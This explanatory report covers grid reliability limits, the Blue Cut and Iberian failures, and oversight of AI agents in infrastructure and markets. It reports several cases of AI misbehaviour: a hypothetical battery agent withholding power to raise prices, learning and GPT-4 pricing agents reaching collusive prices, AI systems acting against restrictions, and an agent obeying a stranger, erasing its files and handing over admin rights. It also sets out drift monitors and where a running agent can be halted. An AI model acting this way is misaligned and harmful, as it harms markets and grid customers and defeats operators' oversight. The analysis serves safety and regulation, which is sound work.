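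If the frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect customers in blocks. Planners for the western grid assume that this automatic load shedding could begin at 59.5 hertz. Utilities choose in advance which neighborhoods lose power first, and nobody consults the residents when it happens.

Power plants have their own relays because running at the wrong frequency can damage a turbine. An owner who cares only about the turbine would disconnect early, but if every owner did this, a small shortage would become a blackout. NERC therefore requires plants to stay connected for a minimum time. The limits below applied to the western grid in 2016 under NERC standard PRC-024-2.

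| Frequency | How long a plant had to stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 59.4 hertz | Indefinitely |
| 59.4 or lower | 3 minutes |
| 58.4 or lower | 30 seconds |
| 57.8 or lower | 7.5 seconds |
| 57.3 or lower | 0.75 seconds |
| 57.0 or lower | No minimum |

At 58 hertz, for example, a plant had to stay connected for 30 seconds. The frequency below which it could disconnect immediately differed by region. It was 57.8 hertz in the eastern grid, 57.5 in Texas and 55.5 in Québec, so at 57.6 hertz a plant in Ohio could disconnect immediately but one in Oregon could not.

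### Orders to plant owners

Automatic responses act first, which gives people time to take over. Under NERC's standards, reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators can give binding "operating instructions", such as an order to raise a plant's output. The plant's operator must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and must say so if it can't comply. Anyone who receives a spoken order repeats it back.

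Losing money is not one of the excuses these rules allow for disobeying an operating instruction. The battery agent imagined earlier held back 36 megawatts because it expected a better price five minutes later. If the grid operator's order had been an operating instruction, the agent would have had no defense. The market's rules may entitle the owner to payment, but that would be settled afterward.

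The federal government can also overrule an owner. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the secretary of energy may order a plant to run during an emergency. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used this power to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open just before its planned closure, and it later renewed the order. Michigan's attorney general challenged the order, arguing there was no emergency. NERC's standards define a frequency deviation to a tenth of a hertz, but the statute leaves the secretary much more room to decide what counts as an emergency.

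### The Blue Cut fire

On the morning of 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire broke out in the Cajon Pass in southern California and spread toward a group of major power lines. The fire caused 15 short circuits that day. Relays cleared them all normally, but after one at 11:45, the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power. The solar plants had stopped producing in response to the short circuit, though the fire had not cut any of them off. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) explains why.

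Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to alternating current in step with the grid. To stay in step, an inverter continuously estimates the grid's frequency from the shape of the voltage wave. A short circuit can make that wave jump, and the inverter may wrongly measure this as a change in frequency.

In a simplified calculation, a 60-hertz wave advances 216 degrees in a hundredth of a second. If a fault knocks it back by 11 degrees in that time, it advances only 205. An inverter that measured frequency over only this interval would get 205 ÷ 360 ÷ 0.01, or about 56.9 hertz. The real frequency of the western grid never fell below 59.867 hertz that morning, but inverters producing about 700 megawatts registered less than 57 and shut down. Their makers had set them to shut down within 10 milliseconds of such a reading.

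The manufacturers had taken the setting from NERC's own standard. In its table, the entry for 57 hertz and below reads "Instantaneous Trip", which manufacturers and solar developers took to mean that a plant must disconnect. NERC's investigators thought it meant only that a plant may disconnect if it needs to protect its equipment. The manufacturers' reading was natural, but because they treated a permission as a requirement, thousands of machines disconnected together.

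A second misunderstanding accounted for most of the remaining loss. Inverters producing about 450 megawatts stayed connected but stopped supplying current because the voltage had fallen more than 10 percent below normal. Some makers called this "riding through" the fault, but a plant that stays connected without supplying current is little help to a grid operator. These plants took about two minutes to return to full output.

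Many inverter makers had also based their settings on IEEE 1547, a standard for small generators on local lines. Its original version encouraged designs that switched generators off quickly when something went wrong, partly so that they would not keep a local line live after the utility had disconnected it. The electrical code required solar developers to buy inverters certified against tests based on that standard, even for plants on the high-voltage grid, where NERC wanted inverters to stay on during disturbances.

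CAISO's staff also intervened. Three plants stayed 400 megawatts below their earlier output until the next day, reportedly because CAISO had ordered them to cut back. The fire caused three more losses of solar power that afternoon, the largest of 311 megawatts, and NERC thought the losses might have been worse without those orders.

The manufacturers tested their explanation by playing recordings of the fault into their inverters, and one model reproduced the false reading. Its maker agreed with CAISO to wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency, a change that could be made in the settings. The voltage problem was harder to fix because at least one maker said 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement, and some makers had gone out of business.

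ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* records that NERC sent an alert to plant owners. But a similar loss followed another California fire in October 2017, which NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes. A revised standard, PRC-024-3, later made clear that plants are not required to disconnect when conditions go outside the limits (the area is not a "must trip" zone), and barred them from disconnecting based on an instantaneous frequency calculation. Large losses continued for various reasons. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four in 2024, the largest of which took 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power off the western grid.

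In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards specifically for inverters. Drafts of the standard on staying connected failed in industry votes, and in August 2024 NERC's board invoked a special procedure to finish it in time. FERC approved the standard, PRC-029-1, in July 2025, nine years after the fire. It requires plants to keep supplying current through a disturbance, not just to have compliant relay settings, and allows exemptions for older plants whose hardware can't comply.

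### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarized the findings in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The panel found no single root cause. It traced the collapse to a rapid rise in voltage that made power plants disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

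The highest-voltage lines in Spain and Portugal run at about 400 kilovolts. Portugal's upper limit was 420, but Spain allowed up to 435 on occasion, as the Spanish regulator had confirmed. A reading of 430 was therefore a deviation in Portugal but acceptable in Spain. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. Some plants could therefore disconnect at the highest voltage that Spain still counted as normal.

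Operators manage voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. A solar farm that cut its output from 100 megawatts to 50 would also absorb half as much reactive power, raising the voltage. These plants had long been required to have equipment that could respond to voltage, but Spain had not used it, as a presentation by the research institute EPRI (2025) pointed out.

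Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to push it up. The voltage also dipped during the swings, so operators switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They still had to reconnect these by hand when the voltage began to climb at 12:32. About 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was on then, and there was no time to connect the rest.

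At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts was lost near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and almost immediately 928 megawatts more across several provinces. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or too quickly to let a brief spike pass. By 12:33:24 Spain had lost its last link to France and the system had collapsed. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could not see or control, added to the losses.

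The automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not save the system. It responds to low frequency, which by then was a consequence of the plants disconnecting. Cutting off customers can restore the balance of supply and demand, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage further when it is already too high. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that more spinning generators alone would not have saved the system either, because Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe.

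The panel recommended that Spain adopt the 420-kilovolt limit, that plants respond to voltage directly and that reactors switch automatically. The lower limit would probably help most before an emergency, by making operators schedule more voltage control for the day. On 28 April, a warning at 420 kilovolts would have given staff only seconds more, so the panel also wanted faster automatic equipment.

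### Blame in Spain

The expert panel said that its report did not assign liability. The panel also had limited independence from the parties. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists experts from the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, among the panel's members, although experts from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the work. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the investigators also had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies.

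Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*). It had argued that conventional plants failed to control voltage as the rules required. Aelec, the utilities' association, blamed Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (conventional spinning generators) and for ignoring repeated warnings about voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

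Each side can cite some of the panel's findings. Several large conventional plants had fallen short of their reactive power targets, but they faced no financial penalty. Red Eléctrica depended on reactors that staff had to switch by hand, and it was not due to start using renewable plants to control voltage until the last quarter of 2025, according to EPRI. The regulator now judging the companies had confirmed that the voltage could sometimes reach 435 kilovolts.

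In April 2026 the CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 more proceedings over power plants (Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026)). The CNMC considered Red Eléctrica's alleged breaches more serious than the generators', but cautioned that a breach did not in itself make a company responsible for the blackout (Diari Catalunya's *CNMC Opens Investigation into Red Eléctrica and Energy Giants for 2025 Blackout*). By October there were about fifty cases. The regulator expected to close them in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's for last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)).

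The first fines were proposed in December for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases fell into the most serious category, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The oil and power company Repsol, which owns one of the installations under investigation, has sued Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for €120 million. Repsol also holds Red Eléctrica responsible, according to Irigoyen's *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* (2026).

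### AI in the control room

AI caused neither the Blue Cut losses nor the Iberian blackout. The inverters and relays followed fixed settings that people had chosen, and the panel's diagram of root causes in Spain does not include AI. The two cases matter for AI because they show how much can go wrong with a limit even without machine learning. An AI controller rewarded for obeying PRC-024-2 as the inverter makers read it would have disconnected too.

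In March 2024, *Critical Risks* (Mittelsteadt, 2024) reported that AI was not widely used in American power, water or pipeline systems, although applications such as forecasting the weather for wind farms were maturing quickly. Later that year, NERC published a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*. It treats AI as a way to support control room operators, for example with forecasts, and does not propose giving it their authority.

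NERC's binding standards already limit how much a control room could hand over to an AI system. Reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators must staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. An AI system can advise these people but can't replace them. No equivalent certificate exists for the staff of a power plant or battery, so an owner has much more freedom to let an AI agent run the equipment. The plant must still follow operating instructions, whether a person or an agent is running it.

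In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and breakers. The guidance is voluntary and has four principles:

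1. Understand AI's risks, and train staff so that they do not lose the skills to work without it.
2. Use AI in operational technology only where there is a good case for it, and ask suppliers how they have built it into their products.
3. Set up governance, including clear responsibilities and continuous testing.
4. Build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely.

The agencies are especially wary of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and advise that these models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also prefer designs in which industrial systems send data out to an AI tool without giving it permanent access to those systems. A utility could then use AI to predict that a transformer will fail, while a person decides whether to disconnect it. This protects the equipment from a faulty or hacked model, but it offers little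 to an owner who buys an agent to control a battery every few seconds.

### Bounded autonomy

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes a way to decide which tasks AI may perform alone. It is mainly about robots and other AI systems with a physical body, but applies its scheme to infrastructure in general. It argues that AI copes well with the kinds of variation found in its training data and poorly with surprises, such as one failure setting off another across several networks. People also have weaknesses in a crisis, including stress and too much information. The paper recommends "bounded autonomy", in which AI acts freely within limits that people set, and the amount of human involvement depends on the task.

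| Form of oversight | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Set safety constraints in advance | Balancing a grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation, predicting maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and the rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

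A system may need to switch between these forms or use several at once. Sharma and Pursiainen accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They draw on technical guidance from the International Organization for Standardization, which includes surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI. For the battery, this might be an ordinary relay that disconnects it at a certain temperature, whatever the agent commands.

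The scheme suits restoration in Spain quite well. Restoring the Spanish transmission grid took until about four the next morning, and several attempts to restart regions independently failed. Staff had both the time and good reason to approve each step. In October 2026 the CNMC warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). An AI system would therefore have had little real experience to learn from.

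Sharma and Pursiainen put people in command during a crisis, but this fits the collapse itself less well. The Iberian grid went from the first major disconnection to total failure in 27 seconds, too little time for anyone to weigh strategic choices. People could have been in command only beforehand, by choosing a safer voltage limit and installing reactors that switched on automatically.

People running other infrastructure have more time to respond or a simpler way to make it safe. On many American rail lines, a system called positive train control applies the brakes if a train is about to exceed its speed limit or travel past the point it is authorized to reach. The driver gets a warning first, and a stopped train is usually safe. Federal rules cap chlorine in drinking water at an annual average of 4 milligrams per liter, and the water plant's licensed operator chooses the dose. Water with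 a bad dose often takes hours to reach customers, so a person could review an AI system's proposed change before it affected them.

Bounded autonomy also depends on somebody choosing good bounds. In the proposal, the human in command, described as a policy-maker, chooses them. On a real grid, many people share that job. NERC's members vote on the limits, FERC approves them, manufacturers translate them into settings, and plant owners install the equipment. In California, the grid lost 1,200 megawatts even though each of them could reasonably believe that the inverters complied.

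## What changes when the system learns or plans for itself?

The inverters in California followed fixed settings, which investigators could look up after the fire. A learning system develops its own settings from experience. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and shifts toward the actions that bring higher rewards. An agentic system built on a large language model instead receives its goal in words. In both cases, the system works out how to reach a goal that people have chosen.

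### How much AI does alone

AI can advise a person who then decides, act under human supervision, or act alone within set limits. By late 2026, investment firms used it mostly in the first two ways.

The consulting firm Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026. According to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI*, 55 percent had built AI into at least one investment process, but few let it make the decisions that move markets. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026), a trade magazine's account of another survey that November, similarly reports that nearly half the firms regularly used generative AI but gave it little autonomy.

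Agents look far more common in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Among 352 firms surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 57 percent of financial technology companies and 45 percent of traditional institutions said they had adopted agentic AI. But the survey covers all of finance, so an agent that sorts customer emails counts as much as one that trades. Firms keen on AI were also probably more likely to reply. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend skepticism about such claims because the industry has no clear definition of adoption.

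A better measure is the share of AI uses in which nobody checks the decision. In a 2024 survey of British firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2 percent of uses were fully autonomous, according to the technology site The Stack. Another 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, and about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with people handling the critical or ambiguous decisions. These figures are old, and an updated survey is under way, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* notes growing intent among firms to expand their use of advanced AI.

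In trading, learning systems have mostly worked on execution, meaning how to carry out a trade that a person has already decided to make. RBC Capital Markets, a Canadian investment bank, launched a reinforcement-learning system called Aiden for this purpose in 2020. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*, interviewed an executive at the asset manager Acadian about AI-driven execution with human oversight. Traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would protect their jobs for a while. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, also expects supervised assistants and tightly limited execution programs to be the norm in the near term.

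Some learning systems have controlled infrastructure directly for years. In 2016, Google's data centers used a system from its AI company DeepMind to recommend cooling settings to staff. In 2018, Google announced that it had let the system apply the settings itself, every five minutes, within safety limits that the local controls checked. Staff could switch back to the ordinary rules at any time. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning system run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and it went into regular use there the following year. These are narrow tasks with good sensors and a conventional control system to fall back on. Grid operators have been more cautious and have used AI mainly for forecasts and advice.

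### A goal without a method

A designer of a reinforcement-learning system writes down a reward and leaves the program to find a strategy that collects as much of it as possible. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the usual form of the goal. The program maximizes the expected value of

*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

Here *R*₀ is the reward now, *R*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a trading program, each *R* might be the return divided by the market's volatility. A return of 2 percent when volatility is 1 percent then gives a reward of 2, while a return of 3 percent when volatility is 3 percent gives a reward of 1.

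The formula measures how well the program did but doesn't specify what to buy or avoid. If the battery agent's reward is its profit, it earns as much by withholding power to push up the price as by correctly forecasting a rise that was coming anyway. The people who wrote the reward may never have considered that the agent could withhold power.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the user hands to the agent. Knight Capital's engineers could compare what their software did on 1 August 2012 with what they had written it to do. When an agent has solution autonomy, nobody has written down the steps it should take, so an unusual action might be a fault or a good idea. Google's cooling system, for example, learned to take advantage of winter weather by making the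 cooling water colder than normal. An engineer who judged it by the usual water temperature would have seen a deviation, even though the system was saving energy.

The people in charge can still set hard limits, as exchanges and brokers already do, and judge the results. But the electricity regulator can't learn from either why the battery held back 36 megawatts. Asking the agent may not help much either. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model will produce a plausible explanation that may not match how it reached the decision.

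The regulator could instead test the agent by rerunning the decision with the same battery and instruction, but without any outside sign of a coming price rise, such as a forecast of high demand. If the agent then delivered its full 60 megawatts, it was probably responding to the forecast. If it still held back, it had probably learned that holding back pays. The test requires the operator to have kept all the agent's inputs and a copy of the agent as it was at 18:00, because an agent that has gone on learning might behave differently a month later.

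### Behavioral drift

Reed and colleagues use the term "runtime behavioural drift" for a gradual change in an agent's behavior as its interactions accumulate. The agent may store notes from earlier tasks and rely on them in later ones. A system that keeps learning changes its own strategy, and a developer may update the underlying model. Behavior can also become wrong without changing, as when a system keeps using a strategy from a calm market in a turbulent one.

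Drift is hard to catch because each step can look reasonable. Suppose the battery agent delivers 58 megawatts instead of 60 in every five-minute period. The grid operator's tolerance is 6 megawatts, so no single reading counts as a deviation. Comparing the agent with its recent past can miss a shortfall that grows slowly, because the baseline moves with the behavior. The price bands on US exchanges have the same weakness because they move with recent prices.

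The cumulative sum is a standard engineering method for finding small, persistent errors. After each period, the monitor adds that period's shortfall to a running total and subtracts a small allowance for ordinary variation. The total can't go below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. With a shortfall of 2 megawatts, an allowance of 1 and a threshold of 5, the total rises by 1 each period and the alarm sounds after six periods, or half an hour. A lower threshold would catch the drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

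This works for the battery's output because the grid operator has specified 60 megawatts. A trading strategy has no such number. A monitor could measure how much the agent's trades differ from those it made during testing, but a good agent should change its trades when the market changes. Someone has to decide how much change is acceptable, ideally before the agent has profited from the change.

Some evidence suggests that monitors can give early warning when people have defined the forbidden outcome. Perez cites an experiment by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of an agent's violations, on average almost four steps before they happened. That may give a person plenty of time to intervene when an agent is filling in forms, but a trading agent could complete four steps before anyone had read the alert.

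### Collusion without an agreement

Drift can be traced to one system, but several systems can also cause harm together while each stays within its limits. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing, where programs that learn separately can end up charging the high prices of a cartel.

The best-known experiment is by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated two firms selling similar products, each with its own learning algorithm that chose one of 15 prices in every round. The algorithms had the previous round's prices as input but could not communicate, and the researchers gave them no information about how the market worked.

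Both used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from charging each price after each possible combination of last round's prices. With 15 prices to choose from, there were 15 × 15 = 225 combinations, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the algorithm moved one entry part of the way toward the new result. With a learning rate of 0.15, an estimate of 5.0 followed by a new result of 6.0 becomes 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 6.0 = 5.15. The algorithm often tried random prices at first, then did so less and less.

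The algorithms typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. If competing firms would earn $100 each and perfectly colluding firms $150, each algorithm would earn $135 to $145. The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own, and both returned to the high price over the next several rounds. This suggests that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, as members of a human cartel do. Collusion weakened with more firms, but in the main version of the experiment four firms still captured more than half of the extra profit.

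Critics have questioned how far this result applies to real markets. In the main version, the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but its real competitors might not behave like the simulated ones. The result also depends on how the algorithms are designed. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when an algorithm also calculated what it would have earned from prices it hadn't charged.

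The best field evidence comes from German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that in areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only when all of them had adopted the software. The researchers couldn't see inside the software and had to infer which stations were using it from changes in how they set prices. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station run more efficiently.

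In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) simulated a few grid-battery operators whose learning algorithms bought and sold stored electricity, told only to maximize profit. The algorithms quickly reached results that looked like collusion. Abada and Lambin attributed this to the algorithms having explored too few alternatives rather than to a sophisticated strategy. They also showed that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the algorithms were still learning, so a regulator that examined only the finished algorithms would miss that chance.

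In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found both kinds of behavior in simulated financial trading. In their model, several traders have advance information about what an asset is worth. If they all buy heavily, the price rises at once and most of the profit disappears, so they earn more as a group by trading cautiously. Q-learning algorithms put in the traders' place earned higher profits than they would have under competition, without any agreement or communication.

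When other investors did little random trading, the algorithms learned something like the punishment in Calvano's experiment. If a large price movement suggested that one of them had traded too heavily, the others traded heavily for a while. When there was a lot of random trading, the cause was a flaw in how the algorithms learned. An algorithm that lost money on a large order through bad luck stopped placing large orders, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. Good luck had no lasting effect, because the algorithm kept placing the order until its estimate was accurate. The algorithms therefore became too cautious over time, which raised their joint profits. Market prices also reflected less of the traders' information, which harmed everyone who relied on those prices.

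Language models can do something similar without such long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market modeled on Calvano's in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Prices were higher when the instructions warned against actions that would undermine profitability than when they mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. Neither instruction told the agents to collude, and a manager could easily have written either one. These results come from simulations, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

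Competition law in the United States and Europe generally prohibits agreements between competitors, but it allows a firm to charge a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same. Algorithms that reach such prices separately may therefore break no rule. A price band wouldn't stop them either, since the prices can be stable. Someone would have to choose a new reference value, such as an estimate of the competitive price, and the firms would dispute it. Another option is to regulate the design, for example by requiring firms to test their agents against one another before using them. This looks more promising than searching for an intention to collude, because the design of the learning process made such a large difference in these experiments.

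### Many agents, one reaction

Agents can also cause trouble together without affecting each other's strategies, if they respond in the same way to the same news. In August 2007 many funds that traded US shares using computer models suffered heavy losses over a few days, although the overall market moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, which pushed prices against other funds that had chosen similar shares. The funds did not need to share any software for this to happen.

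The danger grows quickly with even a modest similarity. Suppose 100 trading agents each place net orders that vary from minute to minute, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical swing) of *s* = $10 million. If *N* is the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of their combined orders is:

*s* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ))

| Correlation between agents | Typical swing in combined orders |
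|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $330 million |
| 0.5 | $711 million |
| 1 | $1 billion |

Each agent trades the same amount in the first and last rows, so firms would breach an individual limit in both cases or in neither. At zero correlation, one agent's purchases mostly cancel another's sales, but even a correlation of 0.1 makes the combined swing more than three times as large.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* also warns of correlated trading by AI. Many firms buy AI from the same suppliers, which is one reason to expect it. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, and that the top three accounted for 44 percent of the model providers that firms named.

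Using models from different developers may do less to prevent shared mistakes than it seems. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These results come from test questions rather than trading, but a firm that switched developers to avoid its competitors' mistakes could still make similar ones.

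*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. It repeats classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models as the traders, each of which has some private information and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their private information than people did and copied the crowd less, but they would follow it when told explicitly to maximize profit. The experiment shows that AI could reduce imitation, one cause of panics. It doesn't establish what happens when the agents' private information comes from the same sources and the same model interprets it.

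Gong argues that the effect on markets will depend less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms distribute, connect and govern them. An agent's operator can't assess this, because it sees only its own agent, and an exchange or grid operator can't tell which agents share a model unless the agents carry identifiers. The Blue Cut fire showed what can happen on a grid when many inverters have the same flaw, and those inverters at least had a published standard that someone could have checked.

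### Six places to stop an agent

Different companies control the parts of an agent like the battery's. The language model produces only text, such as a request to sell 36 megawatts at 18:05. A separate program reads the request and carries it out, using passwords and digital keys from the operator. Perez considers this distinction important because the program is ordinary software. An operator can stop it by cancelling its passwords, whatever the model produces.

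Perez identifies six sites at which someone could halt such a system.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Connections to tools and services | Operator | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the program | Operator or its cloud company | The model, and possibly a new copy of the program elsewhere |
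| The servers running the model | Developer | The program, with commands already sent |
| The processors underneath | Chip maker or regulator | Processors already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | Effects outside the system, and possibly damaged logs |

Suppose the battery's operator decides at 18:03 that something is wrong. If the developer blocks the model, the agent can't make new plans, but its bid for 18:05 stays in the market. If the operator shuts down the server that runs the program, the bid also stays, and a cloud service set up to restart failed programs might bring the agent back within a minute. The developer could shut down the servers that run the model, but that would also cut off its other customers. Cutting the data center's power would affect even more people and might destroy the records the regulator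 needs. Withdrawing the bid and canceling the agent's passwords would probably help most, and the operator can do both alone if it knows about every account the agent uses.

According to Perez, the operator usually controls the connections, but in markets and on power grids someone else controls the other end. An exchange can refuse an agent's orders. A battery's own control system can reject a command to discharge too fast, if the agent can't change that system's settings. Halts like these don't depend on the agent's cooperation or on finding every copy of it, so the older protections on exchanges and power equipment remain valuable even when nobody fully understands the agent.

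They are also safer than telling the agent to stop, because some AI systems have acted against restrictions, both in tests and in an incident in July 2026, while others obey too easily. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger used the owner's display name and told an agent to shut down. The agent complied, erased its own files and gave the stranger control of its administrator rights.

Knowledge is as divided as control. Reed and colleagues explain that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know the task but may never hear about the weaknesses. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined, so nobody knows about them beforehand. This also makes it harder to decide who should pay for the harm. The developer of the battery's model might know that it handles sudden price jumps badly, and the operator might know that prices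 often jump at 18:05. Unless one of them tells the other, neither has a reason to stop the agent at 18:00.

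## What does AI law say about who may stop a running system?

A statute could specify who must stop an agent and on what evidence. The European Union's 2024 AI Act is the most detailed attempt to do this. It divides the responsibility among the person watching the system, the operator, the developer, national authorities and the European Commission. But its rules on stopping cover only some of the systems that run markets and infrastructure, and the most important of these rules do not apply yet.

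### Which systems the AI Act covers

Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. Point 2 of that list covers AI systems that a developer intends as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives the examples of a system that monitors water pressure and one that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. A second list, Annex I, covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts.

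In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the term "safety component" in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

An AI system that chose which neighborhoods to disconnect when grid frequency fell would almost certainly be a safety component. The battery agent is harder to classify because its developer sells it as a way to earn more, and if an ordinary relay protects the battery from overheating, a faulty agent may endanger nobody. A hundred such agents could cause a blackout by holding back power in the same five minutes, but each developer classifies only its own system.

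Developers have considerable influence over whether a system is classified as high-risk. Whether it has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the developer states in the instructions and sales materials. Under certain conditions, a developer can also conclude that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The developer must then record its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment.

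Most trading algorithms fall outside the high-risk list in Annex III. Its finance entries cover AI that rates people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance, and it has no entry for programs that buy and sell shares.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready, so the rules were postponed. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The postponed rules include the stop function, the operator's duty to suspend use and the developer's duty to take corrective action, so at the end of 2026 the Act does not yet require any company to build a stop function or use it.

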